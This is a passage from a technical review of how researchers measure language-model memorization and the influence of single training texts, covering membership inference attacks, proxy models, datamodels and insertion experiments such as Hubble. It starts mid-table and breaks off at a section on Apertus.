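| 489 | 24.4 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 30.2 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 50.9 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing at every model size, so earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. But its AUC never reached 0.7, which suggests that a single training pass over most texts also leaves little evidence that the model was trained on them.

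If all texts were alike, the formula for $d$ would convert an AUC of 0.699 to a $d$ of 0.74, and an AUC of 0.553 to a $d$ of 0.19. By the noise formula for random-subset studies, measuring a text's memorization at three standard errors would then take about 65 models in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. These figures are rough because real texts vary, and some are much easier to detect than the averages imply. Still, 128 models are probably too few to measure the memorization of a typical text in the one-billion-parameter model.

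### What the jagged curve can show

Hayes and colleagues expected roughly the same result at every size, because they increased the training data in proportion to the parameters. Instead, the AUC rose, fell sharply at 489 million parameters, partly recovered and fell again. The models in the table differ in both size and amount of training data, which may have opposite effects, so the table is not evidence that larger models retain less of each text.

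In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of every size on about 8.3 million texts and repeated the attack with 16 random seeds. Larger models were more vulnerable, with LiRA detecting a larger share of the members at any fixed rate of false alarms. The compute-optimal results show only that this pattern need not hold when the corpus grows along with the model.

Training settings could explain some of the jaggedness. When the researchers trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten epochs, its AUC after the first epoch was 0.573, compared with 0.678 for a model of the same size trained for only one epoch. They attribute the gap to different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters). That gap of 0.105 is about three quarters of the 0.142 drop between 302 and 489 million parameters. Switching between several common one-epoch learning-rate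 schedules had a much smaller effect, with AUCs all between 0.660 and 0.676.

Another difficulty is that AUC combines the average effect of a text with the noise around it. If larger models vary more from run to run, the AUC can fall even if the average effect stays the same. The researchers plotted the losses of the IN and OUT models at several sizes for three example texts, and the gap between the groups changed little as the models grew. The average gap across all texts at each size would be more informative and could be computed from the existing reference models, but the paper reports attack success instead.

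The AUC also depends on the measure used. For the same 140-million-parameter design, it was 0.678 using loss and 0.576 using the average of the model's raw output scores. These results are no basis for extrapolating from one billion parameters to a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

### Repetition and order

Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. When the researchers trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a compute-optimal corpus, the attack's AUC was 0.620. Training the same design for two epochs on half of that corpus, which kept the total number of tokens the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. It was only 0.628 after the first epoch, so most of the increase came from the second. The second epoch improved the overall ranking of texts, but at very low false-alarm rates the attack worked slightly less well than after the first.

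With a small corpus and many epochs, membership became almost completely detectable. The attack's AUC on a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and nearly perfect after 13. Zhang and colleagues used a similar setup in 2023, training 112-million-parameter models on about 524,000 documents each for 60 epochs. They were therefore probably measuring memorization in models that retained a detectable trace of almost every document, so their scores are a poor guide to a model that has seen each document once.

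Even within a single epoch, LiRA was more likely to identify texts that the 140-million-parameter models saw late in training, presumably because later updates had partly overwritten what the models learned from earlier texts. Longer texts and texts with unusual words were also easier to identify. The result for unusual words is consistent with the odd-looking documents at the top of Zhang and colleagues' rankings.

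A counterfactual memorization score averages over data order if each reference model reads the texts in a different order. It then fairly estimates a text's typical effect, but the effect in a particular released model could be larger or smaller. To see how much single models differ, Hayes and colleagues treated each of 128 models in turn as the target and the others as reference models. For about 16.8 million texts, they estimated the probability that LiRA would correctly identify the text as a member of the training data. The average was 0.543, with a typical standard deviation of 0.143 across targets, so for many texts LiRA's decision was close to chance.

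Jebreel and colleagues found similar instability in classifiers for images and purchase records. At a very strict threshold, the set of records that LiRA flagged changed greatly between training runs, but the ranking of all records was more stable. In memorization studies that use these models, rankings and averages therefore deserve more trust than a list of "memorized" texts from one run.

### Detectable texts are not necessarily recitable

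Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in its training data, and tested whether the model could reproduce them. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even the training text that was easiest to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. They found no correlation between LiRA's success and extraction.

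A small model that has read each text once can recite very little, which left little recitation for LiRA scores to correlate with. The result shows that a text can detectably change a model's predictions even if the model can't repeat it. A correlation could still exist in larger models or for text that occurs many times.

The figure of 713 in 1,000 also depends on half the pool being training data. Jebreel and colleagues argue that members are usually a small minority of the texts an attacker might test. If only one text in ten were a member, the same threshold would flag about four non-members for every member. The share of members matters less for measuring memorization, because the researchers know which model trained on which text.

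### Estimates from fewer models

An attacker can also use *offline* LiRA, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes as an alternative that needs less compute. It uses only OUT models and flags a text if the target's loss on it is unusually low for a model that never trained on it. This is convenient for a text that turns up after the reference models are finished, but without IN models, the attacker can't estimate the text's average effect.

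Using other texts for comparison can also reduce the number of reference models an attack needs. Hayes and colleagues tested RMIA, which compares the target model with the average of the reference models, then checks whether the result for a text is unusual compared with the results for thousands of other texts. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA had 0.594. With 64, LiRA did better, with 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658.

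Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduced the experiment to two models. They split a fine-tuning corpus into random halves and trained one model on each. For a text $x$ in the first model's half, the score is the average over its tokens of

$$\log \frac{p_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_B(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $p_A$ is the probability from the model that trained on the text and $p_B$ is the probability from the other one. Each model serves as the reference for the other, so every text gets a score. Averaged over random splits and training runs, the score equals counterfactual memorization for subsets of half the corpus. A single pair therefore gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one. Its standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about twice the effect of a typical text even at the highest AUC in the table above.

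The method is more useful for larger effects, such as those from repeated fine-tuning on names and identifiers, and for averages over many texts. Using it alongside three other scores, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models kept memorizing sensitive details until about ten times the epoch at which they best predicted new text. When training stopped at that best epoch, model size had no consistent effect, at least between 70 million and about one billion parameters. Averaging has limits here too, because all the scores from one pair of models share the peculiarities of those two models.

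Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, retrained a reward model on subsets of its data. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model separately on 25 subsets of people's choices between answers, leaving each user out of five subsets. They left out all of a user's choices together because a model could otherwise learn the user's preferences from the rest. The memorization score for one choice therefore includes the influence of the user's other choices, since the OUT models were trained on none of them.

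Each user is left out of only five models, called OUT models, so two users may be missing from many of the same ones, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers searched for an assignment in which no two users shared more than three of their five omissions. They then looked for patterns across tens of thousands of choices instead of relying on individual scores. For example, the models memorized more when users strongly preferred one answer, although a general rule should be easiest to learn in those cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and only ten subsets. The new scores correlated strongly with the original ones but were noisier, so the researchers used them only as a check.

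The table compares these designs by the standard error for one text, assuming independent runs and the same $\sigma$ for both groups. Because $\sigma$ differs between studies, the last column compares the designs, not the studies' actual errors.

| Study | IN models | OUT models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 300 | $0.12\sigma$ |
| Hayes and colleagues | 64 | 64 | $0.18\sigma$ |
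| Verhoeven and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 20 | 5 | $0.50\sigma$ |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 8 | 2 | $0.79\sigma$ |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | $1.41\sigma$ |

### Replacing the OUT models

Some researchers estimate the OUT models' predictions without training those models. Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure, *contextual memorization*, which requires knowing the lowest loss a model could reach on a string without training on it. To avoid retraining for every string, they use the loss on an unseen string equally frequent in the same artificial language. They found that equally frequent strings have similar losses on average, so the error is small. The substitution depends on knowing the grammar, and it is much harder to find an unseen text that is as difficult to predict as a given news report.

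*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* proposes a substitute that works with natural text and a single trained model. Split a training passage into a beginning $p$ and a continuation $s$. The score is

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)},$$

where $q_1, \dots, q_c$ are random beginnings from the training data. If the model gives $s$ a high probability after many unrelated beginnings, then $s$ is probably a common phrase. A high ratio means that this particular beginning makes the continuation much more likely. A passage counts as memorized if the model is likely enough to produce $s$ after $p$ and the ratio is above a cut-off.

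The researchers tested the score on 50 passages from Wikipedia by retraining a 124-million-parameter model without each passage in turn, and found that the score had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. They then applied the method to existing Llama and OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 random beginnings per estimate. In the largest models, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that a recital test would label as memorized failed the new test. The share that passed generally fell as the models grew, although the number that passed rose.

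These results extend to models far larger than anyone has retrained hundreds of times, but random beginnings are an imperfect replacement for OUT models. An OUT model can still use the real beginning to predict what comes next. If a passage counts upwards in Roman numerals, for example, the next numerals are very likely after the real beginning and very unlikely after a random one. The ratio is then high, even though a model that never saw the passage could continue it. The ratio can also be low for a memorized passage that links an obscure event to a famous person, because the name is likely in many other contexts.

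The researchers set the cut-off using continuations known to be easy to predict, which may remove some of these errors, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false positives. They recommend using the score to rank passages, not to measure the size of the counterfactual effect. They have tested it only on models that haven't been further trained as chatbots, because that training changes which random beginnings would be representative.

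## Can small models stand in for large ones?

A researcher who doesn't have the compute to retrain a large model can make the same change to the training data of small models, measure the effect there, and assume that the large model would respond in the same way. Small models used this way are called *proxy models*. If a proxy takes 175 times less compute to train than the large model, training 100 proxies takes less compute than training the large model once.

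*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely use small proxy models to compare data recipes (ways of filtering, deduplicating and mixing text). Using small models to measure memorization and influence requires a stronger assumption, because small and large models must respond alike to single documents and not only to whole datasets.

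### Changing the whole training set

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested the assumption for whole datasets. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten training distributions, using the compute-optimal amount of data for each size. Six distributions came from existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. The other four came from algorithms that select text for its expected effect on a model, including one that picked the text expected to harm the model most. The 760-million-parameter model, the largest their compute allowed, served as the large model. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the small models' losses rose and fell with the large model's across the ten distributions.

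The correlation was generally high for proxies of 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train. The paper's appendix lists about 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Proxies of 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less compute, still tracked the large model well on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, both question-answering datasets.

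A proxy could be useful even if it was bad at the task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, small proxies did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with the large model's. When measured on single test items, the correlation was high for the great majority of HellaSwag items but lower for SQuAD. These results concern the effect of an entire training distribution on one question, so they don't show that the effect of one training document carries over from small models to large ones.

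The design also makes high correlations more likely. A model trained on Markdown files will predict web text worse than one trained on web text, whatever its size, and differences this large are easy to reproduce. The large model also took only about $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, less than a millionth of the compute used for a typical frontier model of 2026.

Wang and colleagues found that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse a proxy's ranking of two datasets. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web corpus, one of which had gone through stricter deduplication. The less strictly deduplicated version gave better results at one common learning rate, and the other version gave better results at a slightly higher one. To see why, consider a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. It changes the loss on validation text by approximately

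$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell,$$

where $\nabla \ell$ and $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}$ are the gradients of the training and validation losses, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how far learning the training text also helps with the validation text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking of two datasets.

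Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate. They compared 23 data recipes on 125-million-parameter proxies and on one-billion-parameter models that they tuned separately for each recipe. When the proxies were trained at a standard learning rate, their ranking of the recipes disagreed badly with the larger models' ranking. At a rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95. This probably wouldn't help measure memorization, because a model that learns so slowly would retain very little of any one document.

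### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

To compare small and large models document by document, researchers need a score for each document. Ilyas, Park and colleagues proposed one approach in *Datamodels* (2022). A *datamodel* is a simple function that predicts how a model would perform on a text $z$ from the list of documents in its training set, without training the model. It is usually linear:

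$$\hat{f}_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z).$$

Here $D$ is the training subset, and the weight $\tau_i(z)$ is the fixed amount that document $i$ adds to the loss on $z$. A negative weight means the document lowers the loss.

One way to find the weights is to fit a regression to the losses of models trained on random subsets. If documents enter the subsets independently, an ordinary regression with enough models gives each document a weight equal to the average loss of its IN models minus the average loss of its OUT models. This weight is the document's counterfactual influence on $z$, measured in loss and with the sign reversed. Other methods estimate the weights from gradients, which takes far fewer training runs.

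The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well a set of weights predicts the results of retraining. The researcher trains models on new random subsets, adds up the weights of the documents in each subset, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the models' losses on $z$. The LDS is the average of these correlations over many texts $z$.

As an invented example, suppose documents A, B, C and D have weights of −0.30, −0.10, 0 and +0.05. We train five models on two documents each:

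| Subset | Sum of weights | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.40 | 2.61 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.30 | 2.70 | 2 | 3 |
| A, D | −0.25 | 2.65 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | −0.10 | 2.95 | 4 | 5 |
| C, D | +0.05 | 2.90 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.8.$$

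Perfect predictions would score 1, and useless ones about 0. Real evaluations need more models than this. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), for example, uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. It also tests the combined effect of many documents, so a high score is only weak evidence that any particular weight is right. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that summing individual scores can miss joint effects. For example, if a report appears twice in the training data, removing one copy may have little effect while removing both has a large one. No pair of fixed weights can represent this.

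Khaddaj and colleagues used the LDS to test proxies for image classifiers. They trained classifiers with about 240,000 to 180 million parameters on ImageNet and estimated the weights separately at each size using TRAK, a gradient-based method. They tested how well each set of weights predicted the losses of the largest classifiers. Weights from the largest classifiers had an LDS of 0.21, and weights from the proxies all had an LDS of at least 0.19, even though some proxies were roughly 1,000 times smaller.

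The proxies therefore lost very little, but 0.21 is already low. Khaddaj and colleagues blame both the weakness of current estimation methods and the randomness of training. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the second factor. If a method's correlation with the average result of retraining is $\rho$, its measured correlation with $R$ training runs per subset is

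$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of data. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaved almost identically in their tests. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. At that level of noise, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was only 0.39.

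But noise only partly explains the low scores, which seem to come largely from poor estimates. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Older methods still reached a correlation of only 0.25 on CIFAR-10, while an exact calculation of each example's effect through the whole training run reached 0.96.

This weakens the ImageNet result as evidence for proxies. A crude method may detect only the influence that classifiers of every size share, such as that of pictures that look alike. A more accurate method might find larger differences between sizes, as Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge.

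One test with language models used the weights of small proxy models to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected text worked better than random text at every proxy size, but the benefit started to shrink once the proxies used only about a quarter of the large model's training compute. Proxies thus seem to need to be closer in scale to the large model when scoring individual documents than when comparing whole datasets.

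### Which passages will a larger model memorize?

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small models can predict which passages a larger model will memorize. The study used Pythia, a family of fully open models trained on the same text in the same order. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The researchers then used the sequences each smaller model had memorized to predict which ones the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize.

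In the table, precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized sequences that the smaller model also memorized. The compute column follows from the parameter counts, since all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters of smaller model | Compute relative to the 12-billion model | Precision | Recall |
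|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160 million | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410 million | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0 billion | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

Recall matters most to a developer who wants to keep private text out of a model's output, because every missed sequence is a possible leak. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45 percent of what the large model memorized. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using small models for this purpose.

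However, the large model had also memorized nearly all the sequences that the small models memorized. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences a small model memorized as a fraction of the number the large model memorized. For the 70-million-parameter model, this is 0.197/0.956, or 0.21, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.21 even with perfect precision. Its recall was low mainly because it memorized so few sequences. A pass-or-fail test of recitation can't distinguish a passage the small model has nearly memorized from one it has barely learned, but a graded measure might.

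Biderman and colleagues also tried *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from partway through training. After 23 million of its 146 million training sequences, the 12-billion-parameter model had a recall of only 0.50 for the sequences the finished model memorized. Recall reached 0.92 after 126 million sequences, by which point most of the training budget was spent. An early draft of the paper gave much higher figures because of an error in the analysis code. In the corrected version, they conclude that checkpoints are about as ineffective as small models once cost is taken into account. A large, partly trained model was the better predictor only for budgets below about 1 percent of the full training run. Above about 10 percent, the smallest model trained on that budget did best.

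Newer work uses graded measures and gets better results. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, predicted memorization from a Pythia checkpoint about 7 percent of the way through training. Their classifier combined the checkpoint's loss on a sequence with features of its gradients, such as whether training on other text would tend to undo what the model had learned about the sequence. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent using loss alone. Loss was a weaker guide in larger models because they also predict unmemorized text fairly well.

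This was a proof of concept on 128 sequences, half of them memorized. As with membership inference, false alarms would be a bigger problem in a real corpus. If one sequence in a hundred were memorized, only about one in 14 flagged sequences would actually be memorized at the same accuracy.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained a classifier to predict, before fine-tuning, which sequences a model would memorize. To get training data for the classifier, they fine-tuned a model on a million sequences and recorded which ones it could recite. The classifier's inputs were how compressible each sequence was, how well the original model predicted it, and how much one training step on it lowered its loss. When they applied the classifier to a million new sequences of web text, the 1 percent ranked most likely to be memorized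 contained 92 to 99 percent of those the models went on to memorize. For conversations with chatbots, the top 1 percent contained less than 10 percent of the memorized sequences.

The results across model sizes fit the pattern in Pythia. A 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93 to 95 percent of the sequences that a 0.5-billion-parameter model had memorized, as well as many others. A classifier trained to predict what the smaller model recited could also rank sequences by their risk of being memorized by the larger one. Its AUC was 0.965 for web text, 0.909 for code and 0.734 for chatbot conversations. However, the classifier's inputs come from the large model before fine-tuning. The method therefore can't predict what a frontier model will memorize when trained from scratch, since no such model exists yet.

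### Average effects and single documents

Small models predict memorization in large models better when it is averaged over many texts. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimated the average counterfactual memorization of groups of texts that Pythia models had read at about the same point in training, and tracked how this average changed as training went on. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well, but the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were less reliable predictors. The paper makes no causal claims about individual texts, and two models could have the same average while memorizing different documents.

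The evidence therefore supports using small models to compare whole datasets, if researchers choose the learning rate carefully, or to study average memorization, at least over the modest range of sizes tested so far. It doesn't yet support using them to measure what a single document contributes to a frontier model. None of these experiments measured one document's counterfactual influence in both a small and a large language model, and the memorization results mostly concern recital instead. A small model would also miss any influence that appears only in larger models, possibly including influence between texts that share meaning but not wording.

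A direct test would train IN and OUT models of two sizes on the same random subsets and compare each document's scores at the two sizes. Each size would need enough models to keep the noise in the scores low. If noise made up half the variance of the scores at each size, their correlation would be only about 0.5, even if every document had the same effect on both sizes.

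## Can a single training run show what a text changed?

A researcher can compare many texts within one model instead of comparing many models on one text. Suppose a researcher writes 2,000 news reports about invented events, picks 1,000 at random and adds one copy of each to a training corpus. After training, the model's average loss is 2.95 per token on the inserted reports and 3.00 on the others. Because the selection was random, the model should have predicted both groups about equally well without the insertions. The difference of 0.05 therefore estimates how much one copy of such a report helps the model predict it.

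This is the average counterfactual memorization of the reports, measured in loss. The left-out reports serve as the control group in place of OUT models.

### What randomization can and cannot replace

Researchers usually vary the number of copies as well. Let $L(x_i)$ be the trained model's loss per token on the text $x_i$, and let $K_i$ be the randomly chosen number of times that $x_i$ occurs in the corpus. The estimated effect of $k$ copies is

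$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,K_i=0} L(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,K_i=k} L(x_i),$$

where $n_0$ and $n_k$ are the numbers of texts in the two groups. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss from text to text, the standard error is $s\sqrt{1/n_0 + 1/n_k}$. With an illustrative $s$ of 0.4 and 1,000 texts in each group, that is 0.018, so the effect of 0.05 in the example would be just under three standard errors from zero.

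A second training run without any inserted texts makes the estimate much more precise. The researcher subtracts each text's loss in one model from its loss in the other, which removes most of the variation caused by some texts being harder to predict than others. If the remaining spread were 0.05, the standard error would fall to about 0.002. The study would take two training runs, while Zhang and colleagues' design takes the equivalent of 100. A developer could also add the texts to a run it had already planned.

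However, the result is an average over texts. For a single report, an effect of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from the variation between texts, which has a spread of 0.4. The second training run doesn't solve this, because the difference between two runs on one text is mostly training noise. The average also describes only the kind of text the researcher inserted, and an invented news report may behave differently from a real one about an event that hundreds of other pages mention.

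The researcher also can't just count copies of texts already in the corpus, because nobody assigned those counts at random. A sentence that occurs a thousand times is usually famous, and people also quote parts of it, discuss it and imitate it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that for OLMo-2 1B, low loss was strong evidence that a sentence was in the training data only when the corpus contained it on the order of a thousand times or more. At those counts, the study could not separate the effect of the copies from everything else that makes a sentence famous. It suggests controlled insertion of unique texts as a way to avoid this problem.

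### Copies, corpus size and timing in Hubble

Wei and colleagues designed the Hubble models around such insertions. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without inserted texts). The inserted texts include book passages, recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, court cases, chat logs and questions from standard tests. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They assigned fewer texts to the higher counts and used fewer different counts for the smaller sets of inserted texts.

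Counting all copies, the inserted texts total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. To keep the assigned counts accurate, the team first removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents so that the model would process it like any other document. Much of the work was editing a corpus that had already been converted into tokens. Reconverting a corpus of 500 billion tokens for every small change can take more than a day, so Khan, Godbole and colleagues (2025) turned the team's scripts into a public tool, *TokenSmith*.

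The simplest membership inference attack, which uses only the model's loss, detects a text more reliably when the training data contains more copies of it. The table gives the attack's AUC for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each AUC measures how well the attack separates texts in the training data from texts of the same kind that Wei and colleagues left out. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

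| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one copy, the attack does little better than guessing, but as with LiRA, there can still be an average effect. By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.539 corresponds to an average reduction in loss of about 0.14 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is now across texts in one model instead of across models for one text. About 950 texts in each group would be enough to measure this effect at three standard errors.

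The number of copies needed to detect an effect depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was significantly lower after 4 copies, but differences in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could infer a missing one almost every time, but an attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

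Wei and colleagues call their main result *dilution*. With the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. The larger corpus makes each text a smaller share of the training data and puts more unrelated text between copies and after the last one. The comparison does not separate these causes.

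The timing of the copies also affected memorization. The team trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. Checkpoints from partway through training showed that the model learned the texts and then lost them once the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. Hayes and colleagues also found that, among texts seen only once, those seen later in training were memorized more. A document's duplication count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of it remains in the finished model.

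Unlike dilution, greater model size increased memorization. Of the two models trained on 500 billion tokens, the larger memorized more on every task at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

The evidence for these three results is somewhat weaker than the evidence on the number of copies. Random assignment makes the texts within one model comparable, but the results on corpus size, timing and model size come from comparing different models, with one training run for each setting. Part of any difference could be due to chance variation between runs. The results point the same way across many kinds of text, which is reassuring, but they all come from the same few runs.

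### Do the inserted texts affect one another?

A run with thousands of inserted texts combines thousands of small experiments, and one text might change the result for another. For example, the biographies follow a common template, so a model that has read a few hundred of them will predict every new one more easily, including those the researchers left out. The comparison within one model removes this shared gain and measures only what a biography's own copies add. Researchers can measure the shared gain itself with a control model trained without any inserted texts.

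Models that had trained on some of a test's questions generally did no better on its other questions than the control models did. They did slightly better on unseen questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and in some settings from HellaSwag. They did worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

To check for interference between different kinds of text, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models. The training data for each included only one of the three kinds, which were texts related to copyright, texts related to privacy and test questions. When tested on its own kind of text, each model behaved like the one trained on all three. This is good evidence that the average results for each kind are sound, at least at that size. It doesn't rule out interference between two texts of the same kind, which the team considered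 impractical to check exhaustively.

Such interference can happen in fine-tuning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that inserting more texts early in training can change how well a model memorizes a particular one, even when the number and position of that text's copies stay the same. If this also happens when a model trains from scratch, the effect of "16 copies" depends partly on what else the researchers inserted.

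In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8 percent. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. One experiment added test answers to the training data, another added facts about fictional entities and a third added synthetic mathematics problems. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies that had each used separate training runs, including Liu and colleagues' study of text that models complete without having seen it.

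All five gave the same qualitative results as the originals. For instance, accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions whose answers occurred 4 times in the training data, and by 19 points on those whose answers occurred 144 times. These gains were smaller than in the original experiment, which had trained for a similar length relative to model size. The replications are therefore stronger evidence against large interactions between the experiments than against small ones.

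The insertions had little effect on the model as a whole. On 10,000 test questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15 percent and the original OLMo-2-1B scored 55.51 percent. The gap of 0.36 points is about half the sampling error expected for two independent samples of that size.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also give a precise definition of what it means for experiments not to interfere. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the result of experiment $i$ when the training run contains the set of experiments $S$. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others,

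$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T},$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In other words, the result of an experiment depends only on whether that experiment is in the run. Testing this directly for ten experiments would mean training a model on each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

Their lower-compute test starts from a checkpoint of an existing model and continues training briefly, with about 1 percent of the data coming from one experiment. They then measure the results of all the experiments, including those whose data the model has not seen. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each experiment's result. Large numbers off the diagonal mean that one experiment's data affect another's result.

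They first tried the test on common benchmarks, where they expected training on one dataset to affect results on another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. In the ten experiments, the effects of one experiment's data on another's results were all small and statistically insignificant. Training on all the data together gave much the same results as training on each experiment's data separately.

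Because the test trains the model only briefly, it may miss interactions that build up over a full run. It also doesn't suit the experiment on verbatim memorization. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or that change a large part of the data. Memorization studies that insert many similar texts conflict with the first part of this advice, so the better check for them is still to train a model on only some of the insertions.

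One of the ten experiments kept the model's knowledge of a set of invented facts close to a chosen level throughout training. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm tested how well the model knew the facts and adjusted how often they would be inserted from then on. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Because the number of copies depended on the model's performance, comparing texts by their number of copies would not estimate the effect of a copy in this design.

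### Inserted books in a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest use of the design so far is in Apertus, a pair of fully open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, training the larger one took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-3 and nearly a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

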